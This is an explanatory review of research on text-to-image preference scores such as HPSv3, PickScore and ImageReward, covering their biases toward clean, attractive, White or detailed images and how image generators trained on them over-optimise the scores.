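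The vision tests also have the same format as the new training data, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the task. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem. It contains pairs of images generated for the same prompt, one of which has a wrong object, attribute, action, count or position. On these pairs, adding CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%.

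That is about 40 more correct answers out of some 720, which is good evidence that the benefit extends to ordinary comparisons. The gains on individual skills are less certain. The largest, from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting, is five more correct answers on about 55 pairs. Accuracy on actions rose by almost seven points, although none of the false prompts had changed an action.

The benefit comes partly from the extra data and partly from the pairing. When Su and colleagues trained on the human choices along with the same sources presented as ordinary questions and answers, the average on the vision tests reached 82.2%, about halfway between the results without the extra data and those with CrossPairs.

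A network of HPSv3's size can also learn to judge spatial relations from pairs of images, if the developers of the pairs carefully control differences in appearance. Tang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs like those in their test. The resulting model, SpatialScore, was right on 95.8% of the test pairs, compared with 60.2% before this training. The training and test pairs came from the same three generators and the same procedure, so the result doesn't show how accurate SpatialScore would be on pairs from other sources.

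### Prompts that ask for something ugly

When a prompt asks for an attractive picture, an attractive image is also faithful to the prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied prompts for which attractiveness and faithfulness conflict. They started from 300 photo captions and picked two to four qualities for each, such as lighting, colour, detail or emotion. A VLM then rewrote each caption to ask for a version that people usually consider bad, such as a blurred, badly lit or bleak one. Guo and colleagues call the results "anti-aesthetic" and point to Expressionism and Dada as art that deliberately broke with accepted taste.

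Guo and colleagues used ten generators, including versions of FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Google's Nano Banana, to produce one image each from the original caption and the altered one. They then scored both images against the altered caption with the preference models. They used a large VLM to label which image followed that caption better, and removed ties. The VLM's labels agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

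| Scorer | Whose choices it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users judging their own prompts | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Users judging their own prompts | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Hired annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Hired annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly hired annotators | 38.1% |

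HPSv3 gave the higher score to the wrong image in more than 60% of pairs. In one example, the prompt was for a poorly lit, noisy, low-quality picture. The image that matched it scored 0.17, and a clean image that didn't match scored 11.56. BLIP and CLIP, the small networks on which several of these preference models are based, identified the right image over 90% of the time, so the altered prompts were not too difficult for small networks.

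The image made from the altered prompt was probably the right answer in nearly every pair, so a scorer that simply rated ugly images higher would have come close to 100%. The test clearly shows that HPSv3 favours clean images even when they don't match the prompt, but the high scores in the table are weaker evidence that PickScore, BLIP or CLIP follow the prompt closely.

Guo and colleagues ran a test on emotions that changed less of the image. They generated a picture of a happy person, then used Nano Banana to edit only the expression, to anger, fear or sadness. The prompt described the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the matching picture in 19% of pairs for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of pairs, and HPSv2 in 70%, 64% and 88%. The happy picture was always the original, so slight damage from editing the other picture may have lowered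 HPSv3's figures. Editing an angry face into a happy one would rule this out.

The preference for clean images extends to photographs. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 pictures from a collection of photographers' work, all with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They used an image generator to make a clean version of each subject, then scored both images against a prompt that asked for the effect. HPSv3 rated the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher for pictures that imitate worn film.

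The comparison with paintings is less convincing. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than most current generators on the HPSv3 leaderboard. But the paintings and the generators' images had different prompts, and scores for different prompts are not on a common scale.

### Rater bias or a failure to read

Guo and colleagues think the models do what their developers trained them to do, which is to find images that most people like, and that the problem is this goal, not a technical failure. Much of the effect may therefore be rater bias. A rater who followed HPDv2's instructions would have picked the sharp picture even if the prompt had asked for a blurred one.

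The ranking in the table fits this explanation. The two models that learned from people judging images for their own prompts did better than all four that learned mainly from hired annotators. A user who asks for a bleak picture presumably wants one, whereas an annotator compares two pictures made for a stranger's prompt. The six models also differ in size, network and training images, so the ranking cannot establish that the raters' task caused the difference.

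The selection of raters and pairs may add to the effect. Annotators for HPDv3 had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs with very high agreement. Guo and colleagues argue that this removes the disagreements in which unusual tastes would appear. Requests for ugly images are also probably rare in the training data, so a network would have few examples from which to learn that a prompt can reverse the usual preference. A failure to learn this for lack of examples would be a sampling artefact.

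Showing Guo and colleagues' pairs to HPDv3's annotators under their original instructions would separate these causes. HPSv3 has learned the annotators' judgement correctly if they also choose the clean images, but has learned a shortcut if they choose the images that match the prompt.

One objection to Guo and colleagues is that blur and noise are technical flaws, and that a tool should please most of its users by default. They answer that, of the qualities they tested, only a lack of clarity could count as a flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose. They accept a default that suits the majority, as long as users can override it by explicitly asking for something else. A preference score that penalises the requested image cannot support such an override.

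### Evidence in the older scores' favour

The small preference models look better on MJ-Bench. Chen and colleagues tested them, alongside VLMs available in 2024, on whether an image matches its prompt. They report accuracy both with pairs that got nearly equal scores counted as errors and with those pairs left out. The last column below is an estimate that gives half a point for each near-tie.

| Scorer | Near-ties as errors | Near-ties left out | Half a point for near-ties |
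|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 | 70.1 | 64 |
| PickScore | 58.8 | 64.6 | 63 |
| ImageReward | 50.9 | 64.7 | 62 |
| CLIP | 38.1 | 59.5 | 56 |
| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | 32.4 | 52.7 | 52 |

When near-ties are left out, HPSv2.1 is the most accurate model tested, just ahead of Gemini Ultra at 69.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that small scoring models are better than open VLMs at judging how well an image matches its prompt. The later version, *MJ-Bench* by Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), repeats this conclusion.

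The conclusion is only partly right, even for 2024. If near-ties count as errors, the open VLM InternVL-Chat scores 55.3%, higher than ImageReward or HPSv2.1. HPSv2.1's 70.1% covers only the two-thirds of pairs to which it gave clearly different scores. Image order also strongly affected InternVL-Chat, which scored 75.8% when the correct image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Open VLMs have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

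The choice of pairs also favoured the small models. Chen and colleagues used a VLM to search Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB for pairs in which the preferred image matched the prompt and the rejected one did not, then checked them by hand. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward learned from the same datasets. Because people had preferred the correct image overall in every pair, it may also have looked better. However, the image-only aesthetic predictor is barely above guessing, which suggests that general attractiveness isn't enough to identify the correct image. The small models' 62% to 64% is therefore reasonable evidence that they respond to the prompt on ordinary generated images.

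Chen and colleagues also trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six judges, then asked people to rank the copies' images by how well they matched 100 prompts. The copy trained on HPSv2.1's feedback had the best average rank, 2.35, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4o's. The difference is small, but a score that ignored the prompt would probably not do so well.

### How much fine reading ordinary prompts need

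A defender of the older scores can reply that most prompts don't depend on left and right. Many users ask for a subject in a certain style, and the usual failure is a missing object or a wrong attribute, which ImageReward and HPSv2 detect fairly well. Of the 724 errors in MJ-Bench's pairs, 479 involve objects or attributes and 130 involve counts or positions. Chen and colleagues did not sample these errors at random, so the proportions are only a rough guide to how common each kind is in practice.

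The CrossPairs experiment provides better support. The additional training made Su and colleagues' model much better at checking prompts, but its agreement with people stayed at 66.3% on ImageRewardDB and rose only from 63.2% to 63.6% on Pick-a-Pic. On prompts and images like these, people's choices seldom seem to depend on the details that the fixed-image test measures. The raters may have overlooked those details or cared more about other differences between the images.

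The reply fails when the user cares about the details. Su and colleagues had two generators produce 50 images for each prompt in GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that ask for particular objects, colours, counts and positions. They kept the highest-scoring image out of 4 or out of all 50 and measured how often it was correct.

| Scorer | FLUX.1-Schnell, best of 4 | Best of 50 | SD-Turbo, best of 4 | Best of 50 |
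|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.8 | 75.7 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| ImageReward | 71.1 | 74.9 | 54.9 | 61.2 |
| PickScore | 70.1 | 71.6 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| HPSv2 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 52.9 | 57.9 |
| HPSv3 | 71.2 | 75.5 | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| Su and colleagues, with CrossPairs | 71.8 | 78.1 | 55.4 | 64.5 |

With FLUX.1-Schnell, the stronger generator, adding 46 candidates raised the results for PickScore and HPSv2 by less than two points, and for plain CLIP by five. When most candidates already contain the right objects, PickScore and HPSv2 mostly rank them on other grounds. The CrossPairs model leads on both generators, but Su and colleagues found that the version without CrossPairs was only slightly behind when used this way, and was not behind for every combination of generator and number of candidates. Much of the CrossPairs model's lead over the older models therefore comes from its better starting network.

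## Tests that change the image's appearance

If a preference model relies on a surface feature, changing that feature should change the score even when the image still matches the prompt. This is a fault if people's choices don't change in the same way. Researchers have looked for this effect with colour, faces, race and gender, and fine detail, but only those studying faces also had people judge comparable images.

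### Colour

Colour would be easy to test directly, but a search of the literature found no experiment that changes only an image's saturation, brightness or contrast and records both the scores and people's choices. Researchers have reported colour leanings, but they observed these in generators trained on the scores.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images, and ImageReward to overexposed areas. They mention this while introducing a new training method and give no measurements. A trained generator can also drift towards a colour because of its existing tendencies or the training procedure, so these developers' observations are only weak evidence of how the models score ordinary images.

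*Follow-Your-Preference++* quantified a similar observation. The researchers trained two models that fill in missing parts of images, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on examples picked by HPSv2 or PickScore. GPT-4 then rated how bright the light, how complex the composition and how vivid the colour were in the results.

| Model trained | Score that picked the examples | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
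|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The researchers conclude that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid images and PickScore to dim, muted ones. The ratings support a difference between the two scores, but its size depends heavily on the generator. The gap in colour is almost 11 points for BrushNet and about one for FLUX.1 Fill. Ratings of both generators' images before training would show whether training with PickScore muted the colours or left them unchanged.

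To find the source of the difference, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from each score's training data. In HPDv2, GPT-4 rated the images people chose higher than the ones they rejected, by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, all three differences were at most a quarter of a point in either direction. HPSv2 could have learned to reward vivid colour from its training data. The Pick-a-Pic result explains why colour might not affect PickScore, but not why PickScore would give muted images higher scores.

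The pattern in HPDv2 could be rater bias, since its raters were told to put looks first. It could also be a sampling artefact, if the better generators in the dataset happened to produce more vivid images. Pairs of images from the same generator could separate these explanations, but HPDv2 has none. Using GPT-4 to rate brightness and saturation is also an unnecessary weakness, because a program can compute both directly from the pixels.

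Some developers have tried to reduce colour effects. Ma and colleagues report that a generator trained on HPSv3 produces more natural saturation than generators trained on older scores. Ban and colleagues randomly varied colour and added pixel noise when they trained the Arena model. Neither replaces testing the finished score on recoloured images.

### How people rank attractive faces

The evidence on faces is much better. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested whether people rank attractive faces higher, then whether preference models do the same. They recruited 51 people online and used the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Each set contained two photographs of celebrities and two images from a face generator, but participants believed that AI had generated all four.

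Some participants were told to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality", and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The researchers compared only the two photographs in each set, so that flaws in the generated faces could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no clear difference.

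Putting the more attractive face first is reasonable under the aesthetic instruction but harder to defend under the fidelity instruction, since both images are real photographs. Mannering and colleagues call this a halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had ranked first. The more flattering photographs may also have had better lighting or sharper focus. The dataset's labels mark none of the photographs as blurry, but that doesn't rule out smaller differences. The p-values show that the tendency is unlikely to be chance, but not how large it is.

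People who spent longer on the survey showed less of this bias, although the relationship was not statistically significant. If the relationship is real, it matters for datasets like HPDv3, whose raters seem to have worked quickly.

### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn pairwise votes into an Elo rating for each generator, which rises with a win and falls with a loss. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between real photographs and generated faces. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, then ran 10,000 simulations with the comparisons in random order. The mean attractiveness ratings were 34.1 for the photographs and 67.9 for the generated faces.

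The generated faces scored about 124 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The researchers then reversed the selection, comparing more attractive photographs (63.5) with less attractive generated faces (53.7). The photographs scored 12 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons.

Mannering and colleagues regard the photographs as the better images, so they take the first result to mean that attractiveness can outweigh quality. But the participants may not have seen a difference in quality. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 points ahead when both groups are equally attractive, so being real seems to have given the photographs no advantage. This estimate is rough because it uses only two results, but it suggests that participants chose by attractiveness between images that looked about equally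 realistic.

The researchers present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness in leaderboards, not a measurement of an existing one. They chose pairs that differed greatly in attractiveness. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't ask for a face, and the effect would change the rankings only if some generators consistently produced more attractive people than others.

### Edited faces

Mannering and colleagues tested the preference models on edited versions of 100 celebrity photographs. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can rebuild a photograph with one attribute strengthened or weakened, to edit each of 40 attributes in each photograph at four random strengths, producing 16,000 images. The preference models scored every image with the prompt "a photo of a face", and the researchers measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

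| Scorer | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | At most 0.31 | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | At most 0.27 | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Four of the five preference models respond more strongly to attractiveness than to any other attribute. They also respond to related attributes. PickScore's scores rise when an edit makes a face look younger (0.56), and HPSv2.1's fall when an edit makes it chubbier (−0.58). Plain CLIP shows no similar pattern. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all started from CLIP, so their response to attractiveness probably comes from training on human choices.

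An edit can change more than its target. The autoencoder learned the "attractive" attribute from labelled photographs, so strengthening that attribute may also smooth the skin or add makeup. The autoencoder may also draw common kinds of face better than rare ones, so a lower score could result from poor editing.

Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs too. They focused on HPSv3 because they believed it was the only one of the five trained partly on photographs, although HPDv2 also contains some. In each of two datasets, its scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. They then predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 attributes, using a regression that drops weak predictors as its penalty rises. "Attractive" stayed in the model up to a penalty of 0.63, and no other attribute remained beyond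 0.25.

The researchers repeated the edited-face test with no prompt, with a short prompt naming the edited attribute, and with a description of each image written by a language model. The language model's descriptions usually weakened the link between attractiveness and the score, and removed it for ImageReward. For the other four models, some of the link remained in all three versions of the test.

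### Rater bias or shortcut

People and preference models both favour attractive faces, so rater bias is the most likely explanation for the models' preference. Most developers asked raters for overall preferences or told them to consider aesthetics, and Mannering and colleagues found that people favoured attractive faces most strongly under that kind of instruction. A model trained on such choices would reflect them accurately if it scored attractive faces higher.

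ImageReward's weaker response fits this account. Its annotators' instructions put less weight on looks, and they described and rated each image before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. But ImageReward is also built on BLIP, while the others are built on CLIP. Mannering and colleagues did not test BLIP without preference training, so the difference could come from the network as well as the raters.

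A model can prefer the same images as people do and still be using a shortcut. If 55% of people would choose the more attractive of two edited faces but the score gap implies that 80% would, the model has learned to rely on attractiveness far more than people do. Checking this requires showing people the edited images. The 47 participants saw other images and had not labelled the training data, so their choices can't show how much of the models' response reflects the raters' preferences.

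### A request for an unattractive face

A general preference for attractive faces is more of a problem when the prompt asks for an unattractive one. Mannering and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that raises an image's score by adjusting the generator's starting noise step by step, while leaving the generator unchanged. They ran 20 steps guided by HPSv2.1 on 5,000 images from each of three fast generators, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network, trained on people's labels, estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1.

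With the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 as the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, but raising the score undid this. The attractiveness of SDXL-Turbo's faces rose from 0.49 to 0.69. In a smaller run with 50 steps, attractiveness increased whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

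This is strong evidence that HPSv2.1 can give a high score to an image that contradicts the prompt. It doesn't show that attractiveness alone raised the score. The attractiveness estimates may partly reflect better-drawn faces, and the network that made them classifies only 81% of photographs correctly.

HPDv2's instructions to its raters may be the cause, as with the requests for ugly images. Whatever the cause, the score does not reflect what the person who typed the prompt wanted.

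Training image generators further on a preference score shifted faces in the same direction. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore, and estimated attractiveness rose over three passes through the data. The faces also became younger and more often female.

### Ordinary images of faces

The edited faces were nearly identical apart from one attribute. Two images from a text-to-image generator usually differ in pose, lighting, clothing and background as well, so attractiveness should explain less of the difference in their scores. Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, from prompts that described faces but didn't mention attractiveness. The table gives the correlation between estimated attractiveness and each score.

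| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

These correlations are much lower than those for edited faces, especially for FLUX.2 Klein, where attractiveness accounts for between 0.5% and 4% of the variation in scores. If FLUX.2 Klein's faces are all about equally attractive, the correlations could be low even if the preference models are as sensitive to attractiveness as they are with edited faces.

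The effect of attractiveness is small for someone choosing among FLUX.2 Klein's images, but it could matter more when comparing this generator with another whose faces are less attractive on average.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with a simple correction:

adjusted score = score + a × attractiveness + b

The researchers chose a and b to make the adjusted score share as little information as possible with attractiveness, while changing the original scores as little as possible. If a is −0.5 and one face is 0.4 higher in attractiveness than another, the correction lowers its score by 0.2 relative to the other's. They fitted the two numbers on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on the other 9,000. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. No correlation in the table was above 0.11 after correction.

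The correction lowers the correlation, but that doesn't mean the score is a better guide to quality. A face with misshapen eyes is likely to be both less attractive and worse drawn, and the correction restores some of the points the face lost for either reason. The correction also has to be switched off when the prompt specifies an attractive face. Comparing the original and corrected scores with new human judgements of fidelity would show whether the correction helps.

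### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects of race and gender. They tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP, VQAScore and an aesthetic predictor by using the scores to change images and by scoring sets of images that differ mainly in the person shown.

For the first test they also used ReNO, with 100 steps and three fast generators. Some of the prompts were for full-body photographs of people in everyday situations, such as a woman holding a book. Raising PickScore had the largest side effect. The share of images that a classifier flagged as "not safe for work" rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose more than twice as much for women as for men.

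Another group of prompts named only an occupation and a setting. The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then raised each score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Of the images that did not show a White person at the start, 89.2% did after HPS was raised, 76.1% after ImageReward was raised and 36.2% after CLIP was raised. Images that showed a White person at the start nearly always still did at the end.

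The search for starting noise had pushed the generator away from what it usually draws, so some images may have returned to its default. That can't easily explain the whole result, because images of Black, Latino and Asian people kept their classification much more often when the scores were lowered. Comparisons between scores are less certain because ReNO gives each score its own weight, so a larger change may partly reflect stronger optimisation.

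The direction of the gender effect also varies. When Abdel Magid and colleagues raised images' ImageReward scores, more than 39% of the women changed into people classified as men. In the smaller run by Mannering and colleagues with HPSv2.1, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and three changed the other way. The first test used prompts about occupations and the second used prompts about faces, so the direction probably depends on the prompt as well as the score.

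For the second test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched images, in which the same scene or portrait appears with people of different races and genders. They scored each image with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a dishonest person", then estimated how much of the score race and gender could predict:

score = baseline + race effect + gender effect + combined effect of race and gender

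HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, for both positive and negative descriptions. This pattern is consistent with the difference coming from the image-only part of the score. VQAScore ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones, so its bias lies in how it matches people to words.

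Occupations produced the largest differences. The scores tended to be higher for men in occupations where most US workers are men, and for women where most are women. But men also scored higher in many occupations with a female majority. The differences were smaller in a collection whose images included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because those details helped the models recognise the job.

### Where the demographic differences come from

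The audit collected no human choices, so it can't show whether the preference models reproduce their raters' biases. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found racial and gender leanings in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore, which makes rater bias plausible. The biases could also come from general training, since CLIP and VQAScore have demographic biases too and weren't trained on human preferences. Preference training seems to have changed the pattern at least partly, because CLIP generally ranks images of Black people last, while HPS ranks images of Asian people last.

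Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, as the researchers acknowledge. A generator may draw some groups better than others, in which case part of the difference in score would reflect image quality. Average ranks can make a very small but consistent difference look important. The researchers used CLIP to classify race and gender in the first test, so the classifier may share some errors with scores built on CLIP.

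These limits cast more doubt on the size and source of the bias than on its existence, which both tests support. Even if the bias came entirely from the raters, few users would want a score that favours images of White doctors when the prompt asks only for a doctor.

### Richly detailed images

A preference for polish would seem to favour images with a lot of detail. Ba and colleagues argue the opposite for preference models built on CLIP and BLIP, which they think inherit CLIP's penalty for unrequested detail. They describe CLIP's score roughly as

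score ≈ shared information / √(prompt information × image information)

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image shows 9 of them and contains 16 units in all, so its score is 9 / √(10 × 16) = 0.71. A richer image shows all 10 but contains 36 units in all, so its score is 10 / √(10 × 36) = 0.53. The richer image scores lower even though it covers the prompt better. The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP compares two lists of numbers and does not count units of information.

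Ba and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model expand 800 prompts with details of style, texture and atmosphere. Six generators made images from the original and expanded prompts. The table shows the change in average score from the plain images to the detailed ones for four generators. The other two, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, gave similar results.

| Generator | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic predictor |
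|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.266 | −0.294 | −0.003 | +0.285 |
| SDXL | −0.032 | −0.064 | −0.001 | +0.411 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −0.081 | −0.082 | −0.001 | +0.252 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.015 | −0.122 | −0.001 | +0.204 |

All three preference scores fell for every generator, but most of the drops were tiny. A gap of 0.08 on ImageReward corresponds to a 52–48 split between the plain and detailed images. HPSv2's drop of 0.001 is also small compared with the usual variation between images. In the study of faces, HPSv2.1's scores for images made from a single prompt had standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.018.

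Another possible explanation for the larger drops for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is that it is the weakest of the six generators at following prompts, and a longer prompt gives it more chances to leave out something from the original request. If so, the preference models may have been right to score its detailed images lower.

Ba and colleagues added a third, more detailed image to each Pick-a-Pic pair, and their results suggest the opposite. PickScore scored the added image above the user's choice 75.4% of the time, HPSv2 71.6% and ImageReward 58.0%. The added images came from a newer generator and were probably better in many ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of detail, but it does show that any penalty for detail is usually too small to outweigh a general improvement in quality.

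Neither test establishes that people prefer the detailed images. Ba and colleagues assigned them first place in the second test. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but didn't compare them with the plain ones. Someone who asks for a simple drawing of a cat may not want an elaborate background, so a lower score for adding one could be correct.

### The ICT and HP scores

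Ba and colleagues trained two new scores to avoid the penalty. The image-contained-text (ICT) score measures how much of the prompt appears in the image and ignores anything extra. For the older images, its training target is CLIP similarity with a ceiling:

target = min(CLIP similarity / threshold, 1)

With a threshold of 0.30, an image with a similarity of 0.24 gets a target of 0.8, and images with similarities of 0.30 and 0.40 both get 1. Every detailed image automatically gets 1. The researchers then trained a copy of CLIP to reproduce these targets on 360,000 sets of three images.

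The high-preference (HP) score comes from the image-only scorer described earlier, which was trained to score the detailed image at least 0.2 above the user's choice, and the user's choice at least 0.2 above the rejected image. Multiplying ICT by HP gives a combined score that is high only if the image both contains what the prompt asks for and looks good.

The combined score agreed with users on 66.4% of the original Pick-a-Pic pairs, well below PickScore. Its advantage on detailed images comes from labels the researchers added to the training data. A model trained on such labels could learn to reward detailed images whether or not people like them.

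Human comparisons of generated images give some support to the new scores. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each score and had ten people compare images for 300 prompts. The version trained on HP beat the original generator in 70.9% of comparisons, and the version trained on ICT beat it in 56.2%. The version trained on the combined score beat one trained on PickScore in 71.4%. People therefore liked what the HP score rewarded, at least in images from a generator that already followed prompts well.

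A scoring model can slightly penalise extra content and still prefer polish, because detail and polish are different properties. A smooth portrait against an empty background, for example, is polished but has little detail. HPSv3's low scores for blur and grain concern polish, while Ba and colleagues' argument concerns content that the prompt doesn't mention.

The evidence on detail is inconsistent. *Follow-Your-Preference++* found more complex compositions after training with HPSv2 than with PickScore, whereas Shen and colleagues say that popular preference models in general favour smooth images with little detail. Shen and colleagues rely partly on Ba and colleagues for this claim, so those two papers are not fully independent. A cleaner test would add background objects or surface texture to otherwise identical images and ask people which version they prefer.

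## What happens when generators are trained to raise the score

A preference score is more likely to fail when a generator is trained to raise it than in an ordinary test. In an ordinary test, the images differ in many ways, so a score that slightly overrates vivid colour will still put most pairs in the right order. Training tends to make the generator exaggerate the features that the score overrates.

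A made-up case shows how even a nearly perfect score can fail. Let s be the distance of an image's saturation from a natural level:

quality = other qualities − 0.05 × s²

score = quality + 0.2 × s

If the other qualities and s each have a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary images, the score has a correlation of 0.98 with quality. A generator trained on this score can first improve the other qualities. When it can't improve them any further, it can still increase s from 0 to 2, which raises the score by 0.2 but lowers quality by 0.2.

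When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

### How training uses the score

Like Xu and colleagues, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, passed the score's gradient back into the generator. They applied their method, DRaFT, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The generator made an image in 50 steps, the preference model scored it, and the gradient showed how to change the generator's trainable weights to raise the score fastest. The gradient became unstable when passed back through all 50 steps, so they got better results by passing it back through only the last few steps or the last one.

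Training on HPSv2 raised the generator's average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354. That gain is about twice the gap between GLIDE (0.236) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (0.279), the lowest- and highest-scoring published generators in the comparison. Training on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 average only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. A general improvement in the images should raise both scores, so much of the larger gain was probably specific to HPSv2.

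Training on HPSv2 made the images more colourful and less like photographs. Training on a mixture of HPSv2, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor produced elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. But it also helped with some prompts, such as "a raccoon washing dishes", which the trained generator followed almost always and the original less than half the time. In the worst failure Clark and colleagues describe, training on the aesthetic predictor alone led the generator to make nearly the same image every time.

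Many later studies use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score and not its gradient. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, often 24. Each image then gets an advantage:

advantage = (image's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 8, 9, 10 and 13, the average is 10 and the last image has an advantage of 1.6. All the images in a group come from the same generator, which makes them harder to compare. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences in score count as much as large ones. This could matter for HPSv3, whose scores vary less among images from a newer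 generator.

### Janus-Pro trained on HPS

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. One of their rewards was HPSv2 (called HPS in the paper). During training, the HPSv2 score and the rating from an aesthetic predictor rose, but results on two automatic checks of whether the image showed the requested objects got worse. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 training steps for HPSv2 because the measurements collapsed soon afterwards.

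The HPS-trained generator produced over-saturated images with striking backgrounds. It also produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged together. These defects appeared under every reward tested, including an object detector, so they are not specific to preference scores.

To test whether the reward models penalise such defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as defective. They measured how often each model scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

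| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than guessing. The instructions to HPS's raters don't explain this, because Wu and colleagues told them to rank a blurry, badly structured image below one that missed part of the prompt. HPS seems to have missed something its raters cared about. However, people in this test marked defects but did not give an overall preference, and a defective image may have been better in other ways. If some of the defective images came from generators trained on HPS, the pairs would also be harder for HPS than ordinary ones.

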